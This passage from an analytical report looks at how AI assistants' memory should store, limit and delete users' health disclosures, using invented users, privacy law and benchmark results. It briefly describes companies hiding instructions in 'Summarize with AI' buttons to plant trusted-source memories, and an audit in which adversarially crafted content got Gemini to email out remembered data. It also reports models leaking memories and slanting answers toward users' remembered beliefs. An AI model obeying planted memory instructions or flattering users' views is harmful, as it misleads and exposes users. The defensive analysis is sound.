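Each memory would need a purpose label, which the software would take from the task and store with the memory. The label on Teresa's pregnancy might read "meals and medicine safety". It has to be narrow enough to exclude some uses, and "personalization" excludes almost none. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* notes that traditional privacy frameworks assume that each app holds its own data. A pharmacy's app and a restaurant's app keep their purposes separate because they are different apps, but an assistant handles both kinds of request from one memory. The label therefore has to stay with the memory, though it is harder to say whether one purpose can stay fixed as a conversation moves on.

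Before saving a memory, the software would check whether a later task within the stated purpose would go worse without it. If not, the software would save nothing. If so, it would check whether a vaguer version would work just as well.

It should also check where the information came from. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Microsoft's security researchers found companies putting instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make AI models remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend their products first. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. A supplement seller could use the same trick to plant a false medical preference in the assistant's memory of Teresa. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) includes permission to write and a visible record of origin among its five requirements for governing memory. The others are retrieval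 limited by who is asking, the ability to undo changes, and verified forgetting.

The software would apply a second necessity test before using a memory. It would leave out the sertraline when Teresa asks for ideas for a weekend away, but include the pregnancy when she asks for dinner ideas. It must run this test before it assembles the prompt, because the model may use anything in the prompt in ways nobody intended, as with the Half Moon Bay sign in Willison's picture. Georgia's health department similarly keeps Daniel's name but sends CDC a code instead.

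Each type of memory would also have a period and an end action, such as deleting the memory, replacing it with something vaguer or asking the user whether it is still true. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes 180 days for long-term memory, "renewed by use", and would store only explicit facts that the user can see. Erasing a memory would also remove it from summaries. These limits are sensible, but a single period for everything suits Teresa badly. If she asked nothing about medicines after March 2025, the memory of her penicillin allergy would expire in September. If she asked about her sleep every few weeks, the sertraline memory might never expire, even after she had stopped taking the drug. Separate periods for each type of record, like those the health agencies use, can avoid both problems.

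The software would log every disposal, as Tasmanian agencies must do in their registers. A log entry reading "deleted gonorrhea" would preserve the information that was supposed to be deleted, so the log should contain only a record number, the rule that applied, the date and the places the information was removed from. An auditor could then check that the schedule works, and a user could get confirmation of a deletion. One participant in Xu and colleagues' study had deleted something twice and received "no notification" that it was gone.

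Finally, the company would have to review any new use of memories before it began. An advertising team that wanted to use memories about users' pregnancies, for example, would need approval from someone outside the team, who would record the reasons in writing. CDC's standards also require a review of risks and benefits, but a company can profit from a new use in a way that a health department usually can't. The reviewer should therefore refuse unless the new use is close to the original one or the user has agreed to it.

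Software would make many of these judgments badly. Xu and colleagues tested how well AI models could sort 1,300 messages into their 15 categories, using the majority view of three researchers as the right answer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94 percent of the labels that applied, but about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. It did much worse on cases where the researchers had disagreed. Wrongly assigned labels would often make the assistant somewhat less convenient, since the software would be protecting a harmless chat. But a missed label could put a record of an infection into memory, and deciding whether a future task will need a fact is harder than sorting messages by subject.

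### Teresa's six disclosures under the design

The table applies the design to what Teresa told ChatGPT in 2025. The periods are illustrative, and nobody has tested them.

| Disclosure | Purpose | What the software keeps | Level of detail | Period | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Safety of medicines and treatment | A saved memory | The drug, and any reaction she described | No fixed end, with a check every two years | She corrects or deletes it |
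| Gonorrhea | One question about sex after treatment | The chat only | Her own words | 30 days | The date passes and the software deletes the chat |
| Sertraline | Questions about sleep and medicines | A saved memory | The drug and the month she mentioned it, with no diagnosis | Six months, renewable | She says she has stopped, or doesn't confirm that she still takes it |
| Pregnancy | Meals and medicine safety | A saved memory with an end date | That she is pregnant, and the month she is due | Until the end of March 2026 | The date passes, or she indicates that the pregnancy is over |
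| Paul's bowel cancer | One message to him | The chat only | Her own words | Seven days | The date passes and the software deletes the chat |
| Alder Street clinic | Moving one appointment | A reminder | The day and time, without the clinic's name | Until the day after the appointment | The date passes and the software deletes the reminder and the chat |

The allergy has the longest retention period because forgetting it could injure her. The assistant should still ask about it occasionally, since many people who believe they are allergic to penicillin test negative. An assistant that never asked could keep steering her away from a good antibiotic.

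Thirty days is long enough for the assistant to remember Teresa's gonorrhea. CDC advises people to wait to have sex until seven days after treatment and until their partners have also been treated, so thirty days leaves time for follow-up questions. CDC also recommends another test after about three months. This is a reason to keep the information longer, but the assistant can instead tell Teresa about the test in its first answer and let her decide whether to put it in her calendar.

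Sertraline can interact with other drugs, so remembering that she takes it could be useful for years, but people also change or stop their medication without telling a chatbot. Six months is a compromise between asking too often and relying on old information. After that, the software should ask whether she still takes it the next time she raises a medical question, rather than send a notification, because someone else might read the word "sertraline" on her phone. It should store the drug's name but no diagnosis, because she never said why she takes it.

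Teresa was nine weeks pregnant in August, so the assistant needs to remember her pregnancy only until around March, when the baby was due. She mentioned it only so the assistant could plan dinners, and using it for medicine safety stretches that purpose, but she would probably be alarmed if the assistant recommended a painkiller without taking the pregnancy into account. Keeping it until March also carries a serious risk, because if she miscarried in September and didn't say so, the memory would remain for another six months. The assistant can reduce the harm by planning suitable meals without mentioning the pregnancy, and by deleting the memory in March without asking what happened.

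Paul gets the shortest fixed period because he isn't a user. He can't see or correct what the assistant holds about him, and Teresa needed the information for only one message. Once the assistant forgets it, it might suggest a wine tasting as a present for him in December, and she would have to explain his illness again. That is a nuisance for her, but it is worth accepting to avoid keeping a file on someone who never used the service.

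The assistant needs to keep only a reminder about the clinic, without its name, because the name would reveal what kind of treatment the user receives. She can type the name again if she needs another email.

After writing the memories, the software would also have to exclude from its memory search the original chats about the allergy, the sertraline and the pregnancy. Otherwise a search could bring back details the software had left out of the memories, as can happen with Claude's chat search.

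By October 2026, the assistant would still have a record of the allergy and, if Teresa had confirmed it, the sertraline. FENCE with its default settings would probably have lost the allergy record within a day, because it treats an allergy like any other health information. The comparison favors rules based on what a fact is for over rules that treat all health information alike.

### What the law already requires

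The GDPR applies to chatbots that companies offer to people in Europe, so its rules on purpose, minimization and storage already cover saved memories. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* why memory is a relatively easy case for the law. Facts a model learned in training are dispersed across billions of numbers, but an application usually saves memories in a form it can search and connect to a person. These saved memories can look much like an ordinary customer database, with the usual duties to give access, correct errors, delete data and limit how long it is kept. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date, which is a problem for a memory that still reads "is pregnant" in October 2026.

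Health information gets extra protection. ConductAtlas' *Memory Feature and Sensitive Health Data Storage* reproduces part of the privacy policy of Mistral, the French company behind the assistant Le Chat. Mistral cites its own "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for personalizing answers in general, but it relies on the user's explicit consent to save health details as a memory. If Teresa lived in Paris, she could consent for herself but not for Paul. The GDPR exempts her when she writes about a friend in private life, but it still applies to the company that stores what she wrote.

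Ireland's Data Protection Commission recently used the GDPR to stop a new use of personal data before it began. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, several companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents extracted from users' private messages, but have now committed not to. The regulator also told companies not to train on health data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and several have promised not to use such sensitive data for training. Because these commitments concern training, they don't determine how long an assistant may remember a diagnosis for its own conversations with the user.

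The GDPR therefore supplies the principles behind most of the design but few of its details. A company must specify its purposes, but it need not label each memory. It must not keep identifiable data longer than necessary, but it makes the first judgment about what is necessary. It must be able to demonstrate compliance, and a disposal log would help, but the GDPR doesn't prescribe one. Some of these duties may also weaken. *AI*, a statement from the privacy campaign group noyb, describes a change to the GDPR that EU member states approved in October 2026 as "creating massive loopholes for AI".

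American law has more gaps. HIPAA protects the clinic's record of Teresa's gonorrhea, but it generally doesn't cover her chat about it with a consumer assistant, because the company is neither treating nor insuring her. If she connects her medical records to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but generally not OpenAI's.

Several states have tried to fill this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that HIPAA doesn't reach. A company may collect it only with the person's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person requested. The company needs fresh consent for a purpose it hasn't disclosed, and users can demand deletion and can sue. This is close to a purpose limit combined with a necessity test. The exception for necessary collection applies when the person the data describe has requested the service.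 Teresa requested it, so on a strict reading the company would, oddly, need Paul's consent to collect the news of his cancer. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue, and Connecticut has added consumer health data to its general privacy law.

Washington's act sets no retention period. California's general privacy law comes closer to a retention schedule, but it lets companies choose the periods. A company covered by the law must tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it will decide, and must not keep the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed.

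The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promised to delete health chats after 30 days and kept them, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies not covered by HIPAA that hold personal health records to tell people when someone obtains their data without authorization, including when the company itself disclosed it. The rule covers records that can draw on several sources and that a company manages mainly for the individual. ChatGPT connected to Apple Health and a hospital's files seems to fit, but it is less clear that an ordinary chat history does.

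The FTC first enforced this rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on prescription drugs. It alleged that GoodRx had shared users' health information with Facebook, Google and others for advertising after promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The settlement also required GoodRx to publish a retention schedule explaining what data it collects and why it needs them. An American regulator has thus already imposed one of the main public health rules on a consumer technology company, though only after the alleged sharing had taken place.

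## The case for letting the user decide

GoodRx's settlement with a regulator required it to publish a retention schedule. The companies that make AI assistants would mostly let each user decide what to keep, and there is a good argument for that. Georgia can't give Daniel a choice about its HIV register because the register protects other people, whereas an assistant's memory of Teresa exists to help her. If she wants it to remember her penicillin allergy for the next forty years, hardly anyone else has a reason to object.

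The argument is stronger for someone with a long medical history. Ruth, another invented user, has lupus, which has permanently damaged her kidneys. She takes seven medicines, has reacted badly to two others and sees three specialists. Explaining all this takes her ten minutes, and if she had to do it in every new chat, she would probably start leaving things out. She explains it once, then stays well for two years and mostly asks about gardening. When she asks what to take for a sore back, an assistant that remembers her kidney damage should steer her away from ibuprofen, which could make it worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a limit of 180 days without use, and an assistant that had deleted her history after that period might recommend ibuprofen.

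A better schedule could make an exception for permanent conditions, but the software would sometimes misjudge which ones are permanent. Ruth already knows that lupus lasts for life and a kidney infection usually doesn't.

Anthropic makes a shorter version of this argument for letting users turn on memory for health, writing that "what some consider sensitive, others may consider useful". Its example is a gluten allergy, which Claude can consider when suggesting recipes for the week. Anthropic gives no figures for how many people this helps, or how much. OpenAI's recall scores measure whether ChatGPT remembers a fact, not whether a patient gets safer advice as a result. The benefit to people like Ruth is easy to believe, but so far the companies have supported it only with examples.

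There is better evidence that people differ in what they want kept. Xu and colleagues interviewed the 15 people who tried their FENCE prototype. One compared AI to "a stranger, except it knows everything", and didn't much mind it knowing someone's race or religion. Another wanted an assistant that got to know its user a little. A third thought of some emotional disclosures as diary entries that the assistant shouldn't bring up later. Four people left all 15 of FENCE's categories protected, and the other 11 released at least one.

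The argument is weaker for Paul, who has no settings to change. The companies also already accept that users shouldn't control some limits, so the remaining dispute is over how many. According to Anthropic, Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks. Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?* describes a similar block on social security numbers and banking data.

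### What the controls do

The table compares the main controls on personal accounts for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Le Chat, a European assistant that Mistral's help pages now call Vibe. The Gemini entries come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the privacy questions published with it.

| Assistant | Health details in memory | Ways to keep one chat out of memory | Training on ordinary chats |
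|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Can appear if the user shares them | Temporary chat | On by default, with its own switch |
| Claude | Left out unless the user turns on sensitive topics | Incognito chat, or an ordinary chat with memory off | On by default, with an opt-out |
| Gemini | Google may use them to personalize answers | Temporary chat | On by default for adults; the switch also controls chat history |
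| Le Chat (Vibe) | Left out without explicit consent | Incognito chat | On by default, with an opt-out |

Mistral's entry for health reflects a recent policy change. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) already relied on explicit consent for health details. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas (2026), in September 2026 Mistral renamed its memory feature Knowledge Base, carried existing memories over, and said it would not seek to store sensitive data without explicit consent.

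Where a user lives also matters. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory under EU and UK law, but it turned memory of past chats on by default when it extended the feature to everyone in Canada, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

Claude's health setting is the most protective of the three American ones, but it covers health, race, religion, politics and gender identity together. If Teresa turned it on so that Claude would remember her allergy, Claude could also save details of her next infection. Claude would show her a notice each time it saved something sensitive, and she could then delete the item. If she turned the setting off again, Claude would remove the sensitive items it had saved, including the allergy.

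Users can also confine memory to a project, which is a folder of related chats. OpenAI describes a project-only memory for hospitals and other regulated customers, in which chats inside the project and chats outside it can't draw on each other. Each Claude project has a memory too, but Claude can use it in outside chats unless the user turns off a setting on the project's page. Confining memory to a project is close to a purpose limit that users set for themselves. Ruth could keep her medical history in a project called "Health", but she would then have to remember to go to that project to ask about her back.

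### Choosing before speaking

Most controls that keep a chat out of memory work only if the user chooses them at the start. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that users must choose before the first message whether a temporary chat may draw on existing memories. Neither kind of temporary chat adds to memory, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours. A Claude user who wants one ordinary chat without memory must also turn memory off before the first message, and Claude can still find that chat later when it searches old conversations.

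Teresa would therefore have had to think about the assistant's memory before she typed "gonorrhea". People who say more than they intended because they are upset or half asleep are the least likely to do this.

Users can more easily decide later to have a chat remembered than to have it forgotten. Saving a temporary ChatGPT chat after it ends makes it a regular chat, which ChatGPT may use for memory and, depending on the settings, OpenAI may use for training. Locking a chat partway through stops new messages from personalizing other chats, but it doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already remembered.

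The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* criticizes Claude's newer memory on similar grounds. Claude now saves information during a conversation, so users lose the pause in which they could have decided the chat wasn't worth keeping. The older system didn't ask them to decide either, but someone who regretted a chat had a little time to act.

Claude handles one choice better by presenting it when the user has a real example to think about. The first time Claude declines to save a detail because it is sensitive, it displays a notice offering to turn on the setting that allows it. If the user accepts, Claude saves such details from then on, so the user may have to repeat the one that prompted the notice.

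Once an assistant has stored something, removing it can take several steps. Suppose Teresa wants ChatGPT to forget the gonorrhea. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. OpenAI may also keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days. Turning memory off leaves Teresa's chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns it back on.

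Deleting a chat can have different effects in different assistants. Google tells Gemini users to delete a chat if they want its contents to stop shaping later answers. In Claude, deleting a chat doesn't remove the memories that came from it. Someone who learned to manage memory in Gemini could delete a chat in Claude and wrongly believe that those memories were gone too.

### What happens when users leave the settings alone

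If the companies want users to decide, a lot depends on what happens to users who never open the settings. King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University examined this question in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They read 28 privacy policies, help pages and similar documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded them against California's privacy law and parts of the GDPR.

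All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon. Its written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot saying that Amazon may use interactions to improve its AI models. Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out. The researchers found no clear way to opt out at Meta.

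They also concluded that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep some or all chats indefinitely. In OpenAI's case, an ordinary ChatGPT chat stays on the account until the user deletes it, which is roughly what a believer in user choice would want. Meta's policy is harder to defend on those grounds because it lets the company keep information as long as it needs to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or other people's interests. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise, so the choice about training also determined how long chats were kept.

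The study covers what the companies' documents permit, and it can't show what a company did with any particular chat. Policies also change quickly, and several changed during the study. But the pattern of training on chats by default has lasted. Mistral AI, which the study didn't cover, also trains on personal users' chats unless they opt out.

Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI and Mistral leave their enterprise customers' chats out of training unless the customer opts in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. It weakens the companies' argument, because if defaults made little difference when anyone can change a setting, there would be no reason to give paying organizations a more private one.

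The wording and design of a switch can also push people toward one answer. OpenAI's training switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", which the researchers describe as an attempt to make people feel guilty about turning it off. In Gemini, one setting called Keep Activity controls both saved history and training. Google says turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Photos, Calendar and several other services. This switch doesn't let users have Gemini remember their chats without also letting Google train on them.

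Ruth wants her assistant to take her kidneys into account when she asks about painkillers. A saved memory is enough for that, whether or not the company trains its next model on her chats. This benefit to her is a reason to keep the memory but not to train on her chats, and the company needs a separate argument for anything it does with her words for its own purposes.

### What people believe about memory

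A choice also means less if the person making it misunderstands what it does. The earlier studies that Xu and colleagues review found that people often only partly understand what an assistant remembers, how it recalls it and how this changes its answers. Many are surprised by what it has kept, and people tend to misunderstand what deleting data does.

Xu and colleagues found similar confusion. Some of the people they surveyed hadn't thought about storage when they typed something sensitive. Others believed deletion was hopeless because the model had already "ingested" what they said. One person who tried the conventional version of the prototype deleted both the saved memories and the conversation, to "cover my bases", and still wasn't sure the assistant couldn't use them.

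Another participant asked the chatbot to forget a phone number. The chatbot said it had, and when asked for the number again, it said it didn't remember. But the number was still visible further up the chat. "I don't believe it," the participant said. The doubt was reasonable, because a chatbot's statement that it has forgotten something is only more text from the model. Someone checking a deletion needs a record from the software that stores the memories.

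Better displays can help. One of the studies in the review found that people rated a chatbot with memory higher when they could see what it remembered than when they couldn't. Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025) reports that users wanted to see what was remembered, and wanted memory to stay on the task. One told the company, "I need a hammer, not a friend." Mistral responded by linking each recalled detail to its source and letting users edit, delete or export their memories. With an export, Ruth could take her history to another assistant without typing it again. But a display helps only those who look at it, and assistants save most memories without any request from the user.

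### Standing rules

Users can make the decision without having to think about it in every chat. They can set a rule once for a whole class of information, and the software can apply it each time. FENCE is the most developed test of this idea so far.

Its categories come from the 179 incidents in Xu and colleagues' survey. Three researchers sorted the first 30 incidents separately, compared their labels and agreed on 14 categories. They added a fifteenth while sorting the rest. No new category appeared after the first 143 incidents, so they recruited 50 more people to check the list, and again found no new categories.

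Four of the 15 categories resemble those that the GDPR already singles out: health, intimate and sexual matters, cultural and ethnic background, and ideological beliefs. Six more cover identifying details, money, legal and administrative proceedings, careers, romantic relationships and family. The other five are less familiar in privacy rules:

- tense or risky relationships with people outside the family, such as friends
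- moments of emotional vulnerability, such as shame or despair
- negative views of oneself
- traumatic or otherwise severe life events
- stigmatized or taboo activities

These last five show what a list written by a company or a legislature can miss. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics ends with "other similar areas", so a user can't tell whether Claude would save a late-night message about feeling worthless. The categories also separate subjects that a simpler list would combine. For example, a user may be happy for an assistant to know that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job.

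FENCE runs a small AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, to identify the categories in each message, and a banner names the ones it finds. The user can then extend the 24-hour countdown to three days or a week, keep the chat in the history but out of memory, or turn it back into a normal chat.

With FENCE, Teresa could have asked for her week of dinners in August and done nothing further. The assistant would have taken her pregnancy into account in its answer and deleted the chat the next day. If she wanted it to remember the pregnancy, she could have said so after seeing the banner. In ChatGPT, she instead has to act before she starts the chat if she wants it forgotten.

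The 15 people in the comparison used both FENCE and the conventional version, in varying order. Each version's account already contained 12 saved memories and eight old conversations, and both versions had the same tools for deleting memories. Twelve of the 15 found FENCE's memory easier to understand, 10 trusted it more and 10 found it more usable.

These results deserve little weight for several reasons besides the small numbers and short sessions. Everyone in the test had already wanted an AI to forget something, so they were a sympathetic audience. FENCE's setup screens explained how its memory worked, which may account for part of the improvement in understanding. All the participants lived in the United States and used the software on a researcher's shared screen.

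Xu and colleagues also take the ratings as a sign that people didn't experience stronger protection as a loss. But the harm from forgetting comes later. Ruth wouldn't notice that her assistant had forgotten her kidney disease until she asked about her back, perhaps two years later, and she might not notice even then. Nobody in the study used FENCE for long enough to miss anything. Answering the companies' main argument would require a longer trial with people who depend on what the assistant remembers.

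The small model that FENCE runs also misses more labels than Gemini 3.8 Flash did in the researchers' sorting test. It found about 82 percent of the labels that applied. A message in two protected categories needs only one correct label to stay out of memory, so the share of messages left unprotected would be somewhat smaller than the share of missed labels.

Participants sometimes objected even when FENCE had identified a category correctly. One said it made little sense to exclude a long-running chat, which might contain months of useful material, because of one sensitive remark. The same person wanted an assistant to remember a fictional character's traumatic past for the next chapter of a story. Another noted that people may think "personal identifying information" means only information about themselves. Teresa could make that mistake with Paul, although FENCE has a separate category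 for family and other close relations.

Xu and colleagues accept that a category alone isn't enough to decide what to do, and they suggest letting users write exceptions. Ruth could tell the assistant to keep her diagnoses and medicines until she changes them, and Teresa could tell it to keep her allergy but forget everything else about her health after a day. When a memory serves only the user, a compulsory expiry date would add little to rules like these. It would still protect people who never write a rule, so the default matters as much here as it does for training.

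The rules would also have to cover information the user didn't type. Telling Gemini to forget her pregnancy would have been of little use to Teresa if Gemini could save it again from an appointment email. Xu and colleagues therefore want the same rule to apply to connected apps, with a record of where each memory came from. They also want companies to publish the definition of each protected category, with examples of borderline cases, and to keep dated versions so that users can see when a rule they chose has changed.

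## The case for judging each use by its context

Suppose Teresa tells her assistant to remember her penicillin allergy and forget everything else about her health after a day. Her instruction covers what the assistant stores, but not where it may later mention the allergy. The allergy belongs on a form for her dentist, but it would be strange in an email to her landlord about a broken boiler.

Some privacy researchers think that where information goes matters more than whether someone keeps it. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. People tell doctors, banks and friends private things without feeling wronged, so privacy can't simply mean secrecy. Each of these settings has norms about who may pass what to whom. Under the theory, whether a flow of information respects privacy depends on whether it follows the norms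 of the setting in which the person shared it.

Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, describe a flow by the theory's five parameters:

- the subject, who is the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as confidentiality, consent or legal compulsion

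When an Atlanta laboratory reports Daniel's HIV test, he is the subject, the laboratory is the sender and the health department is the recipient. The type of information is a positive result with his name attached. The transmission principle is that the law compels the report, and the department keeps it confidential and uses it to control disease. If the laboratory sent the same result to Daniel's employer instead, only the recipient would change, but a lawful report would become a serious violation. It would also be a serious violation if the department sold its list, which would change only the transmission principle.

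Under this theory, the public health rules are a set of norms for one setting. They work fairly well there because a health department has a narrow job and mostly shares information with the same few recipients. They may suit an assistant less well, since it could write to a doctor, a landlord and a former boyfriend in one afternoon.

### One memory, several tasks

One morning Teresa asks whether she can take a cough medicine containing dextromethorphan, which can interact dangerously with sertraline. That afternoon she asks for an email to her manager explaining that she has been late because she is sleeping badly. The assistant should use its memory that she takes sertraline to answer the first question, and leave the drug out of the email.

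A retention period can't separate the two tasks, because the memory is equally old in both. A purpose label does better, but the working design's label, "questions about sleep and medicines", would still let the assistant mention the drug in the email, because the email is about sleep and the label doesn't specify a recipient. A narrower label might have excluded the email, but someone would have had to foresee that email in June, when Teresa first mentioned the drug.

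The table runs the sertraline and Paul's cancer through the five parameters for three tasks each.

| Information | Task | Subject | Sender and recipient | Transmission principle | Should the assistant use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | Check a cough medicine | Teresa | Assistant to Teresa | She shared it to get advice about her health | Yes, by name |
| Sertraline | Explain her lateness | Teresa | Teresa to her manager | Employees choose which medical details to share | No |
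| Sertraline | Fill in a form before an operation | Teresa | Teresa to an anesthetist | Medical confidentiality | Yes, once she has checked the form |
| Paul's cancer | Choose his birthday present | Paul | Assistant to Teresa | Paul told a friend, who may use it to be considerate | Yes, without mentioning it |
| Paul's cancer | Invite mutual friends to dinner | Paul | Teresa to the friends | Paul decides who else knows | No |
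| Paul's cancer | Find out when she should be screened for bowel cancer | Paul | Assistant to Teresa | Paul told a friend, who may use it to be considerate | No, because he isn't a relative |

If a user set one rule for all health information, the assistant would treat all six tasks alike. With the seven-day limit on Paul's illness, it would handle the dinner invitation correctly but could make a mistake with the birthday present. Judging by context avoids that mistake, but it means keeping Paul's diagnosis for months without his knowledge.

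### What disabled users want remembered

In a September 2026 study, Taheri and colleagues showed how people make these judgments themselves. They interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked whether they had disclosed a disability, six first described giving the assistant an instruction. One blind participant, for example, tells it to leave out unnecessary punctuation, which a screen reader would read aloud.

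Seven participants welcomed memory because it saved them from repeating themselves. But assistants also used remembered facts where they didn't apply. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, although none are there in the evening. Another participant, who does research for clients, found that the assistant had attributed a client's details to the participant.

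The interviewer suggested a control on each message for choosing whether the assistant should remember it. Four of the eight people who discussed the idea rejected it. One objected that nobody could specify in advance when a fact would be relevant: "I can't define that." This objection is probably the best argument for judging each use by its context, and it applies equally to purpose labels. When someone mentions a fact, neither they nor the software can predict what the later tasks will be.

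Two participants said they would judge a remembered detail by its relevance to the current task. One also wanted the assistant to say where the detail came from and why it was bringing it up.

The participants didn't all agree, though. One wouldn't want anything medical saved, however relevant it might become, and another proposed a one-year limit. Taheri and colleagues also found that people had two recipients in mind, the assistant in the conversation and the company behind it. People had detailed views about what the assistant should bring up and when. Their expectations of the company were more general, such as not linking data to a person's identity, using it only for limited purposes and not keeping it for long. Those expectations are close to the public health rules.

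Twelve interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Most participants were experienced with technology, they relied on recall, and the interviewer sometimes gave her own example before they gave theirs.

### How well models make the judgment

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on writing messages to other people on a user's behalf. Each of the ten invented users had about 147 remembered facts about matters such as health, money, housing and legal trouble, and around 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model received all the user's facts and wrote the message.

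The researchers had GPT-5 label which facts belonged in which message while playing three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy. They kept a label only if it was the same for all three. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked what each message had revealed.

Qwen-3 32B, an open model that anyone can download, had the worst result. It revealed 69 percent of the facts that it should have withheld from at least one recipient. This measure is strict because a fact counts as leaked if it appears in even one unsuitable message across all the tasks and five attempts at each, so the figure is not the share of messages that leaked something. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 15 percent, but it also included only 44 percent of the facts that recipients needed, the smallest share of any model.

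The severe measure does capture how small risks add up. If a fact has a probability *p* of appearing in each unsuitable message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 2 percent risk per message becomes a 55 percent risk over 40 messages. GPT-5 leaked 0.1 percent of the facts after one task, 9.6 percent after 40, and 25.1 percent when each of the 40 tasks was attempted five times. Few people ask for the same message five times, so 9.6 percent is closer to ordinary use.

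Models often covered the right subject but included too much information about it. In messages to a college's financial aid office, GPT-5 supplied 82 percent of the financial facts the office needed but leaked 14 percent of those it didn't need. One message to such an office gave the date a doctor had increased the user's blood pressure medication.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) tested 18 models on answers given to the user. In 200 of the tests, a model received a question along with memories from unrelated parts of the user's life, and it failed if any of three answers used those memories inappropriately. The median failure rate was 53 percent, and rates ranged from 4 percent for GPT-5.2 to 91 percent for a version of Qwen3. These rates probably overstate how often users run into the problem, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories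 and questions that made other models fail.

Another 200 tests checked whether remembering a user's beliefs made a model agree with the user when it should have answered neutrally. The median failure rate was about 98 percent, and even GPT-5.2 failed 59 percent of the time. For example, if Teresa had once said that antidepressants make people numb, an assistant might slant its summary of the evidence on sertraline toward her view. A rule about who may receive information wouldn't prevent this, because the information goes back to the person who supplied it.

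Two studies from June 2026 tested newer models. For *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 everyday requests that a model could answer well without any sensitive memory. In one, the user wants a quiet Saturday that will help them feel like themselves again. The assistant remembers that they like painting and that they have been through a gender transition. A good answer might suggest sketching and would not mention the transition.

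The researchers scored unrequested use of the user's history on a scale from 0 to 100. Without memory, every model scored close to zero. With memory, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 9 and 27, depending on how the software supplied the memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, scored between 51 and 83.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read emails, calendars and files as well as memories before writing something. They collected judgments from 599 people on what counted as a leak and gave them to two AI models, which scored the new responses. They used only scenarios in which other models had already leaked. For each test, the table shows one model from each of the three largest American assistants, with no special instructions about privacy.

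| Test | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts leaked at least once in messages to others | November 2025 | GPT-5: 25 percent | Claude Sonnet 4: 44 percent | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 46 percent |
| Questions where an unrelated memory affected an answer | February 2026 | GPT-5.2: 4 percent | Claude Opus 4.5: 18 percent | Gemini 3 Pro: 60 percent |
| Responses by agents that leaked something | June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 23 percent | Claude Opus 4.7: 34 percent | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 41 percent |

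Each row measures a different kind of failure, so the table can't show whether models are improving. All three companies have also released newer models since these tests. But the differences within each test are large, so how much users can rely on an assistant's judgment depends a good deal on which assistant they use.

These tests ran models in a laboratory, but Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited five assistants as the companies offered them in June and July 2026. When Gemini could send email, they measured a 31.9 percent leakage rate of remembered information to an outside recipient. They describe the outside content in this trial as adversarially crafted, so the figure is better evidence of what an attacker could extract than of Gemini's ordinary mistakes.

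A message can reveal a memory without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of a user's memories and tried to infer from the reply whether a particular memory had been among them. In some cases this worked better than guessing, even though the reply never discussed the memory. This required a purpose-built method, which Teresa's manager is unlikely to have. But the result makes "use it without mentioning it" a less certain protection, especially in messages to other people.

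### Two technical remedies

An assistant can organize memories before giving them to the model. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual single list with groups under headings such as health, employment and finance, without changing the memories or the model. Another AI model sorted the memories, and in the best version it could add its own headings, such as family.

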